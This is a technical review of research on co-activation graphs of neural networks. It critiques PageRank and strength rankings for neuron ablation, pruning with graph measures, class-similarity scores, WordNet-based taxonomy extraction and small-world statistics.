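Horta and colleagues call a neuron unimportant if they can remove it without a significant drop in accuracy. They compute the centrality of every node, then remove the node with the highest score from the graph and its neuron from the network. Horta specifies in his thesis that removing a neuron means setting its weights and bias to zero. They then measure the accuracy and repeat these steps. In a second series, they remove the node with the lowest score each time. They run both series with strength and with PageRank, on the three networks whose communities they had studied.

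| Data set | Removal by PageRank | Removal by strength |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High scores: large loss. Low scores: stable for longer | High scores: large loss |
| Handwritten digits | High scores: large loss. Low scores: stable for longer | Similar for high and low scores |
| Fashion-MNIST | High scores: large loss. Low scores: stable for longer | The reverse: low scores matter more |

The paper concludes that PageRank could reveal important neurons, and that strength is not very informative for the digits. It plots the curves without tabulating their values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

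The loss of accuracy accumulates, so after 50 steps the curve shows the effect of removing 50 neurons together, not the importance of any one of them. The order can also change as neurons are removed. In the six-node graph, $b$ starts second to $c$, but removing $c$ deletes the bridge edge and lowers $b$ to 1.4, so $a$ is next with 1.5.

Two controls would make the result more convincing. The first is to remove neurons at random. Horta and colleagues don't describe doing this, so the curves can't show whether high-PageRank neurons matter more than average or only more than low-PageRank ones. The second is to compare each neuron with others from its own layer, because the paper ranks all layers together. Layers near the input usually have fewer filters than later ones, and losing ten filters from a small early layer can disrupt every layer after it. If PageRank were high in such layers, it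 would predict damage without distinguishing between neurons in the same layer.

The published steps also do not exclude the output classes, which are nodes in the graph. Removing the "truck" output would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about ten percentage points, because the network could hardly ever classify trucks correctly. A ranking with a few class nodes near the top would therefore appear very good at finding important neurons.

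### Why the two rankings should agree

It is odd that PageRank worked on all three data sets when strength worked on only one, because on an undirected graph the two are nearly the same measure. Without random jumps ($d = 1$), the PageRank equation becomes

$$PR_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\frac{PR_j}{s_j}$$

Suppose each node's PageRank is its share of the total strength, $s_j/2m$, where $m$ is again the total edge weight. Substituting this on the right gives

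$$\sum_j A_{ij}\frac{s_j/2m}{s_j} = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_j A_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{2m}$$

which is the share of node $i$, so the equation holds. The strengths cancel because a strong node receives more but also divides its score among more edges. If the graph is in one piece, this is the only solution whose scores add up to 1, and the two rankings are identical.

Random jumps move the scores slightly towards equality. In *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, Grolmusz (2012) shows that with uniform jumps, PageRank equals the share of total strength only if all nodes are equally strong. He also shows that if $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the strength shares and $1/N$, the corresponding sum for the strength shares and the PageRanks lies between $\frac{1-d}{1+d}D$ and $D$. In the six-node graph, $D$ is 0.138, so the bounds at $d = 0.85$ are 0.011 and 0.138. The actual difference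 is 0.016, close to the lower bound, and the order of the nodes doesn't change.

Larger graphs behave similarly. Perra and Fortunato computed PageRank for a web graph with 794,184 pages and about 6.5 million links, ignoring the direction of the links. The part of PageRank that comes from following links was distributed much like the number of links per page, and they found the same in many other graphs. Similar distributions don't prove that the two measures rank the same nodes highest, but they make a large disagreement less likely.

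Horta and colleagues reply that a node with low strength may still have a high PageRank, so their results don't contradict each other. This can happen if the node's neighbours have few other edges and pass most of their scores to it. *Power-law hypothesis for PageRank on undirected graphs* (2024) sets a limit for unweighted graphs, where a node with $k$ edges can have at most $k$ times the average PageRank. In a graph with 92 edges per node, this limit is loose, since a node with only ten edges could in theory still have ten times the average. But its neighbours would need to have hardly any other edges, which is unlikely in a co-activation graph because neurons that correlate strongly with the same neuron usually correlate with one another.

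### What could separate them

Damping can make the rankings by PageRank and strength differ after the graph breaks up. Removing $c$ from the example leaves two pieces, one with $a$, $b$ and $X$ and the other with $d$ and $Y$. Random jumps give each piece a total PageRank in proportion to its number of nodes, however weak its edges are. Nodes $d$ and $Y$ therefore get a PageRank of 0.20 each, while $X$ gets 0.19, even though $d$ and $Y$ each have a strength of only 0.6 and $X$ has 1.3. Something similar may happen late in a long series of removals. This effect can't explain a difference before the first removal, because Horta and colleagues chose their threshold to keep the graph in one piece.

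They also report that the calculation starts with a value of 1 for every node and stops when no score changes by more than 0.001. This tolerance seems too coarse, because the formula above gives an average PageRank of 0.00025 for 4,012 nodes. If the program followed the formula literally, it would stop while the starting values still affected the scores. Their remaining effect would be roughly proportional to strength, so the error would bring the PageRank and strength rankings closer together. But this may not have happened, since the current version of their database, Neo4j, uses a scale on which the average is about 1.

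More seriously, the software may have treated the edges as directed. According to Neo4j's user lesson *Configuring projections for undirected relationships*, the database stores every relationship with a direction, and users have to configure undirected treatment. PageRank scores depend on incoming relationships, according to Neo4j's manual page *PageRank*, while degree centrality counts outgoing ones by default, according to its *Degree Centrality* page. These pages cover the current release, but Horta and colleagues used an earlier one.

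The effect of such a setting would be large. Suppose the program stored each edge of the six-node graph only once, from the node listed first to the one listed later:

| Node, in order of storage | Outgoing strength | PageRank from incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.5 | 0.025 |
| $b$ | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| $c$ | 1.5 | 0.037 |
| $d$ | 0.6 | 0.042 |
| $X$ | 0 | 0.053 |
| $Y$ | 0 | 0.075 |

The rankings are now almost opposite, and PageRank follows the order in which the program stored the nodes. If Horta and colleagues stored their edges from later layers to earlier ones, PageRank would be highest near the input and outgoing strength highest near the output. That would fit the Fashion-MNIST result, where the two measures gave opposite results. But it doesn't fit CIFAR-10, where removing neurons that scored high on either measure did serious damage. This explanation would also require that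 they never removed the output classes, which would have the lowest PageRank and so would go first in the series that kept accuracy stable.

The two publications also use different formulas. The 2021 paper uses edge weights in both measures, while the thesis defines degree as the number of edges and prints the PageRank formula without weights, dividing each neighbour's score by its number of outgoing links. Neo4j also ignores weights unless the user specifies them. Mixing weighted and unweighted scores could change the order somewhat. For example, a neuron with 100 edges of weight 0.3 has more edges but less strength than one with 40 edges of weight 0.8. However, a complete reversal is implausible because all weights lie between 0.3 and 1, so a neuron with four times as many edges as another always has higher strength.

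The opposite results may also be partly due to chance. If accuracy depends mainly on a handful of neurons, swapping a few neurons near the top of a ranking could change the whole curve. It isn't clear from the publications which explanation is right. Correlating the strengths with the PageRanks on each of the three graphs would show whether the rankings differed. If they agreed closely before the first removal, small differences in the order must have caused the opposite results. Otherwise, the software settings would be the first thing to check.

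### Betweenness and information flow

Davis and colleagues used betweenness to find the neurons through which most information passes. Their edges connect only consecutive layers, so a path from an input to an output follows the computation, unlike the paths in a co-activation graph. But if all edges counted equally, every neuron in a fully connected hidden layer would have the same betweenness. Any differences must come from the mutual information on the edges or from missing edges, and Davis and colleagues don't explain how they converted mutual information into distances.

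Removing the two silent neurons in the iris network mentioned earlier would change nothing, and one can find them from their activations, without a graph. In a pruning experiment, Davis and colleagues set connections to zero one after another, starting with those with the least information. They report that accuracy started above 96%, fell little at first, and then declined to about 33%, the level expected from guessing among three species. Again they give no random order for comparison, and networks this small may contain many connections that hardly matter.

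They also used the graph to estimate how much each input contributes to each output, by multiplying the edge values along every path from the input to the output and adding up the products. To test this on MNIST, they compared the estimates with the mutual information measured directly between inputs and outputs, and did the same for two established methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so a value of 1 means that the distributions don't overlap at all. Their method scored 1.0, SHAP 0.75 and Integrated Gradients 0.25. They conclude that their method matches best, but unless the table is mislabelled, it did worst and Integrated Gradients came closest.

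### What activity reveals about a neuron's importance

Centrality in a co-activation graph is computed from activations alone, so it can identify important neurons only if a neuron's activations indicate how important it is. Researchers have tested this mostly with class selectivity, which measures how much more a neuron responds to its preferred class than to others. One might expect a neuron that responds only to trucks to be essential for recognising them.

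The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments in which Morcos and colleagues switched off single neurons in image classifiers. Most removals had little effect on accuracy, and the size of the effect had little to do with how selective the neuron was. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports an experiment that progressively removed filters from ResNet-50, a large image network. Removing the most selective filters first did less damage than removing filters at random. A ranking by activity can therefore be worse than a random order at finding important neurons, which makes the lack of a random-order comparison in Horta's experiment more of a problem.

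Other results give more support to activity as an indicator of a neuron's importance. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) summarises earlier work in which neurons for general features strongly affected overall accuracy, while neurons for a single class had a smaller but noticeable effect. Removing a class-specific neuron sometimes improved the detection of an unrelated class. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), more than twice as many neurons were most selective for one class as for another, and almost three times as many mainly affected the first class when removed as mainly affected the second. Both counts are higher for the same class, but they may not refer to the same neurons.

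Duplicate neurons may explain part of the disagreement. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which removing neurons cumulatively suggested that selectivity is useful after all. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks largely don't need selectivity and that reducing it can improve performance.

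None of these studies measured strength or PageRank. A neuron that responds to general features may correlate with many others without favouring any class, so centrality could identify important neurons that selectivity misses. But like selectivity, centrality doesn't account for what later layers do with a neuron's output.

### Centrality and simpler scores

To be useful for finding important neurons, centrality should also do better than scores that are easier to compute. The simplest is a neuron's average activation, or another measure of its size, over a sample of inputs. Another uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's error $L$ changes with a neuron's activation $a$. Setting the activation to zero changes the error by approximately

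$$\Delta L \approx -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Training software can compute this for all neurons in one backward pass per batch of inputs. It is only an approximation, and it still measures neurons one at a time, so duplicates remain a problem. But it accounts for the later layers. If their weights for a filter are zero, the filter's gradient is zero, even if its strength is the highest in the graph. Horta and colleagues do not compare their rankings with either score.

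*LLM-Rank* (Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner, 2024) provides the most useful comparison, although its PageRank uses the structural graph. It calculates a neuron's score partly from the scores of the neurons that feed it, in proportion to the absolute learned weights, and partly from the size of the neuron's own activation. It then removes the same share of neurons from every layer, which avoids the confusion between layers in Horta's experiment. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained, averaged over four fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The row for weight size ranks neurons by the sum of their absolute weights.

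| Neurons ranked by | 10% removed | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank with activation size | 91.7% | 78.7% | 66.3% | 54.5% | 45.0% |
| Activation size | 88.4% | 77.4% | 65.3% | 54.3% | 44.4% |
| Weight size | 90.3% | 77.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 41.3% |
| Random order | 85.4% | 72.4% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 32.9% |

PageRank does best in every column, but on average it keeps only 1.3 percentage points more than activation size alone, compared with 9.3 points more than a random order. The PageRank score already includes activation size, so the graph itself adds little. Activation size does slightly better once 40% or more of the neurons are removed if we use a more lenient measure, whether the right class is among the network's top five predictions.

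Importance in this graph also flows only forwards, so a neuron scores highly if important neurons feed it, whether or not later layers use its output. Reversing the direction, so that a neuron gains importance from the neurons it feeds, seems more sensible for deciding which neurons to remove.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a larger advantage for PageRank on a language model with three billion parameters, which averaged 53.3% on six tests before pruning. After they removed 5% of the model, it averaged 49.5% when pruned by PageRank, 43.5% with SliceGPT, an established pruning method, and 32.7% when pruned by weight size. They didn't include activation size in this comparison, although it had been the closest competitor in the smaller networks. They didn't test a gradient-based score on either kind of network.

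### Pruning with other graphs

Horta and colleagues suggest that low PageRank could guide pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 prune networks with graph measures, but the edges in their graphs are not correlations between the activations of single neurons.

Tan (2026), in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, comes closest, because activation patterns over a set of inputs enter the calculation. The graph follows the network's own connections, and the measure, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, ranks edges instead of nodes. It compares the distance between two connected nodes with the average distance between their neighbourhoods:

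$$\kappa_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_{ij}}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the nodes, and $W_{ij}$ is the smallest average distance needed to move the neighbours of $i$ onto the neighbours of $j$. If every edge in the six-node graph has length 1, the edge between $a$ and $X$ has a curvature of 0.5, because the two share a neighbour. The bridge between $b$ and $c$ has a curvature of $-0.67$, because their other neighbours are three steps apart. Tan treats edges with negative curvature as bottlenecks to keep and those with positive curvature as dispensable. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method identified more unimportant edges than existing pruning methods.

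*Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) compares curvature with edge betweenness in networks that classify chest X-rays. The algorithm removes a share of the lowest-ranked edges, starting with half of the edges and adjusting the share over five rounds. It trains each smaller network and accepts it only if its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all at least as good as before. Because the algorithm retrains each smaller network, it tests which wiring can learn the task but doesn't show which connections a trained network was using.

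*Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning* (2025) connects neurons whose learned weights are similar and removes those with low eigenvector centrality. This score, $x_i$, is proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores:

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant for the whole graph. The paper presents the method as a way to remove redundant neurons, but it may do the opposite. Take a layer with ten near-copies of one neuron and ten neurons that resemble no others. The copies support one another's scores, and the ten distinctive neurons score zero. Removing half of the layer would keep all the copies and delete everything else. Pruning a co-activation graph by low strength or low PageRank carries the same risk, because near-copies also have strongly correlated activations.

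## Class similarity, mistakes and extracted taxonomies

Besides ranking hidden neurons by strength or PageRank, researchers can use a co-activation graph to compare output classes. Community detection gives only a rough comparison, because two classes are either in the same community or not. A similarity score for every pair can show more detail, such as whether "truck" is closer to "automobile" than to "ship". Researchers can then check whether the network confuses the most similar classes most often.

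### Neurons that two classes share

The simplest score counts shared neighbours. If $N(X)$ is the set of nodes with an edge to class $X$, the Jaccard similarity of two classes is

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|N(X)\cap N(Y)|}{|N(X)\cup N(Y)|}$$

Suppose "truck" has edges to five filters, "automobile" has edges to four, and they share three. Together the two classes have six different neighbours, so their similarity is $3/6 = 0.5$. The score ignores edge weights, so a filter that correlates with "truck" at 0.31 counts as much as one at 0.9.

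Horta calculated this similarity for every pair of classes in the networks for handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, and counted how often each network confused the two classes. The Spearman correlation between similarity and number of mistakes was 0.50 for the digits and 0.66 for Fashion-MNIST. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so if similarity and mistakes were unrelated, the correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The pairs are not independent, because each class belongs to nine of them, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

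The true relation may be stronger than the measured correlations, because random variation in small counts of mistakes lowers the correlation. Both networks had an accuracy above 97%. If that applies to the 10,000 test images, each network made fewer than 300 mistakes, or fewer than seven per pair of classes on average.

Horta and colleagues go further and hold the classes with many shared neurons responsible for most of the mistakes. They suggest fine-tuning the shared neurons so that the network can distinguish the classes better. A correlation doesn't support this, because trucks and automobiles look alike, which could cause both the shared neurons and the mistakes. The arithmetic of the output layer also suggests looking elsewhere. The difference between two class scores is

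$$z_{\text{truck}} - z_{\text{auto}} = \sum_i \left(w_{\text{truck},i} - w_{\text{auto},i}\right)a_i + \text{constant}$$

where $a_i$ are the activations in the last hidden layer and $w$ are the learned weights. A neuron with the same weight to both classes cancels out, so it has no direct effect on which of the two scores is higher. The network may confuse trucks with automobiles because the neurons that respond to only one of them are too weak or too few. Fine-tuning the shared neurons in one copy of the network and the unshared ones in another would show which matter more.

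### Simpler ways to compare classes

A confusion matrix shows directly which classes the network confuses, by counting how often it gives images of one class the label of another. A graph that predicts these counts with a correlation of 0.66 cannot replace them. It could be useful where the counts are unavailable or too small, because building the graph requires images but not their correct labels.

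The correlation between two class scores has the same advantage, and it is a single entry in the table used to build the graph. It may contain most of the information in the Jaccard similarity, since two outputs that rise and fall together will tend to correlate with the same hidden neurons. Horta doesn't compare the two measures. If the output correlations had a correlation of 0.7 with mistakes and 0.8 with the Jaccard similarities, controlling for them would reduce the correlation between Jaccard similarity and mistakes from 0.66 to 0.23, so the hidden neurons would add little to the prediction.

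The learned weights offer a comparison that needs no images at all. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, represent each class by its vector of weights from the last hidden layer and measure the cosine similarity of these vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. This is closely related to the correlation between the class scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the last hidden layer, the Pearson correlation of two scores is

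$$r_{XY} = \frac{w_X^{\top}\Sigma\, w_Y}{\sqrt{(w_X^{\top}\Sigma\, w_X)(w_Y^{\top}\Sigma\, w_Y)}}$$

When the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\Sigma$ cancels out and the correlation equals the cosine similarity of the weights.

Filus and colleagues tested whether these similarities match the mistakes of eight networks trained on mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs with 100 classes. They built one graph of classes from the weights and another from the confusion matrix, kept only the strongest links in each, and measured how many links the two graphs shared. The overlap was greater in networks that linked classes to their close relatives in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The last layer's weights therefore contain some information about mistakes, so a co-activation graph would have to predict mistakes better than those weights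 do to justify the extra work.

Researchers had also compared classes by their neurons without correlating pairs of neurons. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) estimates the probability that an image of a given class activates a given neuron above a threshold. Each class then has a list of probabilities, one per neuron, and the network may have trouble separating classes with similar lists. This method needs labelled images.

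The co-activation graph could show where in the network two classes are similar, which a single correlation between their outputs can't. For example, shirts and coats might share many neurons in the early layers and few in the later ones, and a researcher could list the shared neurons and switch them off. Horta mentions the analysis of separate layers as an advantage over methods that use the confusion matrix, but his experiments on class similarity combine the layers in a single graph.

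### From the graph to a tree of classes

Similarities between pairs of classes can also show whether a network arranges them in a hierarchy, with dogs inside mammals and mammals inside animals. Horta extracts such a taxonomy with a method that Martel and Zouaq designed for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. The method turns each node into a vector, groups the class vectors into a tree, and then labels the branches with WordNet categories.

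The vectors, or node embeddings, place nodes with similar surroundings close together. Horta compares two ways of computing them:

- Node2Vec takes random walks through the graph and trains a small neural network to predict which nodes appear near one another on the walks.
- FastRP (Fast Random Projection) gives every node a random vector, repeatedly averages the vectors of each node's neighbours, and adds up the results of the rounds with chosen weights.

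Embeddings can detect similarity that the Jaccard score misses. In the six-node example, $X$ and $Y$ share no neighbours, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. But a random walk that chooses edges in proportion to their weights reaches $c$ from $X$ in two steps 10% of the time, and $b$ from $Y$ 11% of the time. The lists of probabilities of ending at each node after two steps from $X$ and from $Y$ have a cosine similarity of 0.20. FastRP compresses this kind of information into a short vector of 128 numbers for most of Horta's graphs and 256 for the largest networks.

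The hidden neurons influence the embeddings, but only the class vectors enter the next step, agglomerative clustering. Every class starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one contains all the classes. The merges form a tree. For 100 classes, it has 99 merged clusters in addition to the 100 single classes. Several criteria can determine which clusters are closest, such as the average or maximum distance between their members. Horta tries five of these criteria, with Euclidean and, where possible, cosine distance.

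The tree has no names yet for its larger clusters. Horta takes candidate names, called types, from WordNet and scores how well cluster $c$ fits type $t$:

$$F(c,t) = \frac{2N_{c,t}}{N_c + N_t}$$

$N_{c,t}$ is the number of classes of type $t$ in the cluster, $N_c$ is the number of classes in the cluster, and $N_t$ is the number of classes of type $t$ in the whole data set. In Horta's example, one cluster contains all three kinds of car in the data set and nothing else, so its score for "car" is 1. Another contains two kinds of dog and two kinds of cat, so its scores for "dog" and "cat" are both $2 \times 2/(4+2) = 0.67$. If there are no other animals in the data set, its score for "animal" is $2 \times 4/(4+4) = 1$, so the cluster is named "animal".

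Several types may fit the same cluster best, so the program gives each type its own cluster, choosing the assignment with the highest total score. It then removes the clusters without a name. Horta also simplifies WordNet, where a category can have several parents. He keeps one path to each class and removes categories with only one subcategory, because a network can't distinguish a category from its only subcategory. The result is two trees with the same labels, one from the network and one from WordNet.

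### Semantic adequacy

Horta calls the agreement between the two trees semantic adequacy. If $E_t$ is the set of links in the WordNet tree and $E_e$ the set in the extracted tree, the score is

$$F = \frac{2|E_t \cap E_e|}{|E_t| + |E_e|}$$

The direct score counts only links between a label and its immediate parent. Because both trees have the same labels and therefore the same number of these links, the score is the share of labels with the right parent. The transitive score counts the links from each label to all its ancestors. WordNet has "shepherd dog" between "German shepherd" and "dog", so if the extracted tree puts the German shepherd directly under "dog", that link is a mistake under the direct score but correct under the transitive score.

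The experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes, and ImageNet. For each data set, Horta tested a VGG-16, a ResNet and a "hierarchy-aware" ResNet, which has extra branches that learn to predict broad WordNet categories as well as the class itself.

Before building any trees, he checked whether the cosine similarity of two class embeddings agrees with how many mistakes the network makes between them and with how close the classes are in WordNet. The table shows the Spearman correlations, with Node2Vec first and FastRP second.

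| Data set | Network | Agreement with mistakes | Agreement with WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.09 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.41, 0.38 | 0.36, 0.27 |
| | Hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 | 0.48, 0.41 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.44, 0.45 |
| | ResNet-152 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.43, 0.54 |
| | Hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.48, 0.61 |

The low agreement with mistakes on ImageNet is partly due to how few pairs of classes have any mistakes. With the 150,000 test images that Horta lists and an error rate of 25%, at least 92% of the 499,500 pairs among the thousand classes would have none. These pairs would all tie for last place, so even a perfect measure of similarity could reach a correlation of only about 0.46. The observed values of 0.12 to 0.16 are still low compared with that maximum, but less so than they first appear.

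The next table gives the best semantic adequacy for each network, again with Node2Vec first and FastRP second.

| Data set | Network | Direct | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Untrained VGG-16 | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.24, 0.28 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.50, 0.44 | 0.38, 0.34 |
| | Hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.40, 0.36 |
| ImageNet | Untrained VGG-16 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.03, 0.02 |
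| | VGG-16 | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.34, 0.41 |
| | ResNet-152 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.41 |
| | Hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.53, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.43 |

With Node2Vec, the hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 puts 55% of the labels under the right parent, compared with 23% for the untrained network. Horta considers scores around 0.50 reasonable for networks not trained to recognise hierarchies. The difference between trained and untrained networks is large enough to show that training brings the graph closer to WordNet. As with the communities of classes, though, the output correlations alone, or the last layer's weights, might give equally good results.

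### Why an untrained network scores 0.22

An untrained network has learned nothing about its classes, so its direct score of 0.22 most likely comes from the labelling, which uses the correct WordNet type of every class to find the best name for each cluster. As Horta stresses, the types play no part in training or clustering, but they do affect the score.

His example with two dogs and two cats shows how. Suppose a network wrongly pairs each dog with a cat. Each pair scores 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat", so the program names one pair "dog" and the other "cat". It names the cluster of all four "animal". One dog is correctly under "dog", one cat is correctly under "cat", and both types are correctly under "animal". Four of the six parent links are right, which gives a direct score of 0.67. The transitive score is higher, at 0.80, because all four classes are also correctly under "animal".

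The labelling helps less in a large tree, but 0.22 is a better baseline for the direct score than 0. The untrained baseline could also be improved by randomly swapping the classes at the ends of a trained network's tree and repeating the labelling, which would show what a tree of that shape scores by chance.

The transitive score of the untrained network is less certain because two publications report different values. *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.13 on CIFAR-100 with both embeddings, while the thesis gives 0.04 and 0.03. All scores for trained networks are the same in both publications.

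The higher value is more plausible. If both trees have "entity" at the top, every other label is correctly below it, which gives a minimum transitive score of

$$\frac{2}{\bar{a}_t + \bar{a}_e}$$

where $\bar{a}_t$ and $\bar{a}_e$ are the average numbers of ancestors per label in the two trees. A score of 0.03 would require these averages to add up to at least 57. Even a golden retriever has only 17 ancestors in the full WordNet hierarchy, so a typical label in the extracted tree would need 40 or more. With 100 classes, that is possible only if the program adds the classes almost one at a time, and it is unlikely to do so under all five clustering criteria. A score of 0.13 requires the averages to add up to only 15. The lower figures could still be right if the top label differed or Horta left it out of the count. If 0.13 is correct, the trained VGG-16's transitive score of 0.24 with Node2Vec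 is less than twice the untrained score, not six times as high.

The publications also describe the comparison with WordNet differently. The thesis measures distances in the simplified tree, while the workshop paper uses a standard similarity function on the WordNet hierarchy. The two methods should usually give somewhat different correlations, but all twelve printed values are the same in both publications, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

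### Comparing networks by their trees

Horta proposes using semantic adequacy as well as accuracy to choose between networks. The printed scores are each network's best result over all the clustering criteria and distances, which he selects by comparing the trees with WordNet itself. This raises every network's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. Someone building a taxonomy for classes without a known hierarchy couldn't choose the settings this way, and would probably get a worse tree.

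Because a best result may be an outlier, Horta also uses a t-test to compare the networks' scores over all settings, after removing unusually low scores. The hierarchy-aware ResNets have significantly higher transitive scores than the ordinary ones on both data sets, though the direct scores don't differ significantly on CIFAR-100. The test treats different ways of clustering the same graph as separate observations, so a significant result means that the difference is consistent across settings, but doesn't show that it would persist after retraining.

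He also suggests that deeper networks learn better hierarchies, since the ResNets generally score higher than VGG-16, but his tests don't fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 is significantly better than VGG-16 although the two have almost the same number of layers. On ImageNet, where ResNet-152 has more than nine times as many layers as VGG-16, the difference is not significant.

Another weakness of the ImageNet comparison is that the two graphs cover different parts of their networks, because Horta left out some layers to save computation. The ResNet-152 graph contains only the last eight of the network's 50 blocks and the output layer, while the VGG-16 graph starts at the first layer and omits the two hidden layers closest to the output. Later layers usually distinguish classes better, so this choice could favour the ResNet. The ResNet-152 embedding also uses 256 numbers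 per node and ten rounds of averaging, while the VGG-16 embedding uses 128 numbers and three rounds. The workshop paper doesn't mention the missing layers.

The hierarchy-aware and ordinary ResNets have the same layers in their graphs and the same embedding settings, which makes that comparison fairer. The objection is that the hierarchy-aware networks' extra branches learned categories from WordNet, and the score measures agreement with WordNet. However, those categories are too broad to have taught the networks the lower parts of the hierarchy directly. For CIFAR-100, the most specific level has only eight categories, and one of them, "whole", includes both animals and vehicles. For ImageNet, it has 16, which separate living things from artifacts but not dogs from frogs. A better score for those lower parts might mean that broad categories help a network organise narrow ones, but a single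 score for the whole tree doesn't show where the improvement occurred. The two CIFAR-100 networks also trained with different learning rates, which could account for some of the difference.

### Amphibians, plants and coral reefs

Individual branches are more informative than the overall score. Horta compares the "amphibian" branch of the ImageNet tree for two networks. The hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 has one wrong link there, and VGG-16 has seven, including one that makes "plant" a kind of amphibian.

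The odd placement of "plant" under "amphibian" could reflect what the network learned, but the labelling could also have produced it. Every type must be assigned a cluster, even if its classes are scattered over the tree. If the clusters that match "plant" best are assigned to other types, "plant" may be assigned to one that contains hardly any plants and happens to lie inside the "amphibian" cluster. Printing the score $F(c,t)$ next to each label would show whether this happened, and leaving out labels with a very low score would prevent it.

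Differences from WordNet aren't always mistakes, either. Filus and colleagues found that one network's weights linked coral reefs to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, and to boletes, mushrooms that grow in groups as corals do. In another network, robins were close to stages, perhaps because the photographs had similar backgrounds. WordNet places all three pairs far apart. The link between robins and stages could point to a weakness, since a network that relies on backgrounds may fail when they change. But photographs of rock beauties often contain coral reefs, so learning that link helps a network recognise the fish, even though it lowers its semantic adequacy score.

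## Comparing whole graphs across networks and sets of inputs

A taxonomy compares networks through their classes, so those classes must have known meanings. Other methods reduce the graph itself to a few numbers, such as its modularity. Researchers can use these numbers to compare networks that share no neurons, or the same network on different inputs.

### Density, clustering and path length

The density of a graph is the share of possible edges it contains. The six-node example has 7 of 15, so its density is 0.47. Nodes $a$, $d$, $X$ and $Y$ each have a clustering coefficient of 1, because each has two neighbours that are connected to each other. Nodes $b$ and $c$ each have a coefficient of 1/3, so the average is 0.78. The average path length is the number of edges on the shortest path between two nodes, averaged over all pairs, which is 1.8 in this example.

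A small-world graph has much more clustering than a random graph of the same size and density, but paths that are about as short. A common score combines the two comparisons:

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}$$

$C$ is the average clustering coefficient and $L$ is the average path length. A graph is usually called small-world if $\sigma$ is above 1, which is easy to achieve in a sparse graph. A random graph with the size and density of Horta's CIFAR-10 graph would have a clustering coefficient of only 0.023 and an average path length of about 2.1. If the actual graph's values were 0.4 and 3, $\sigma$ would be about 12.

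Comparing graphs at equal density removes one source of error, but not the larger one, which is that correlations produce triangles by themselves.

### Why correlation graphs look clustered

Suppose 800 of the 4,012 neurons each correlate at 0.6 with the contrast of the image and have nothing else in common. Any two of them then correlate at $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. With a threshold of 0.3, all 800 are connected to one another and have a clustering coefficient of 1, while the whole graph has a density of 4%. Their clustering is 25 times that expected in a random graph of the same density, solely because they all respond to contrast.

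Small samples add triangles to the graph even when neurons have no shared cause. With 12 inputs, about 17% of pairs of unrelated neurons have a correlation above 0.3 by chance. But if one neuron correlates above 0.3 with two others, those two correlate above 0.3 with each other about 36% of the time. The graph therefore has about twice the clustering of a random graph.

A null model that moves edges around at random can't correct for this, just as it can't for modularity, so the random graphs have to come from correlation matrices too. The Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer algorithm, for example, gives every neuron a list of random numbers and computes the inner product of each pair of lists. It sets the length of the lists and the distribution of the numbers so that the resulting matrix has about the same average and variance as the real correlations. A researcher can generate a hundred such matrices,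 turn each into a graph by keeping the same share of the strongest entries, and compare the clustering of these graphs with that of the real one.

In *ConwayNet*, clustering was six times as high as in a random graph, but some of that excess would probably also appear in random correlation matrices. Zhang and colleagues took small-world graphs as a sign that deep networks and brains are organised alike, but a shared contrast response alone would make the graph of almost any image network look small-world.

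### Counting pieces and holes

All these measures depend on the threshold. Persistent homology avoids choosing a single threshold by lowering it gradually and recording how the shape of the graph changes. The method comes from topological data analysis, the study of the shape of data. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) report in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* that the largest group of this field's applications to neural networks concerns the hidden and output neurons.

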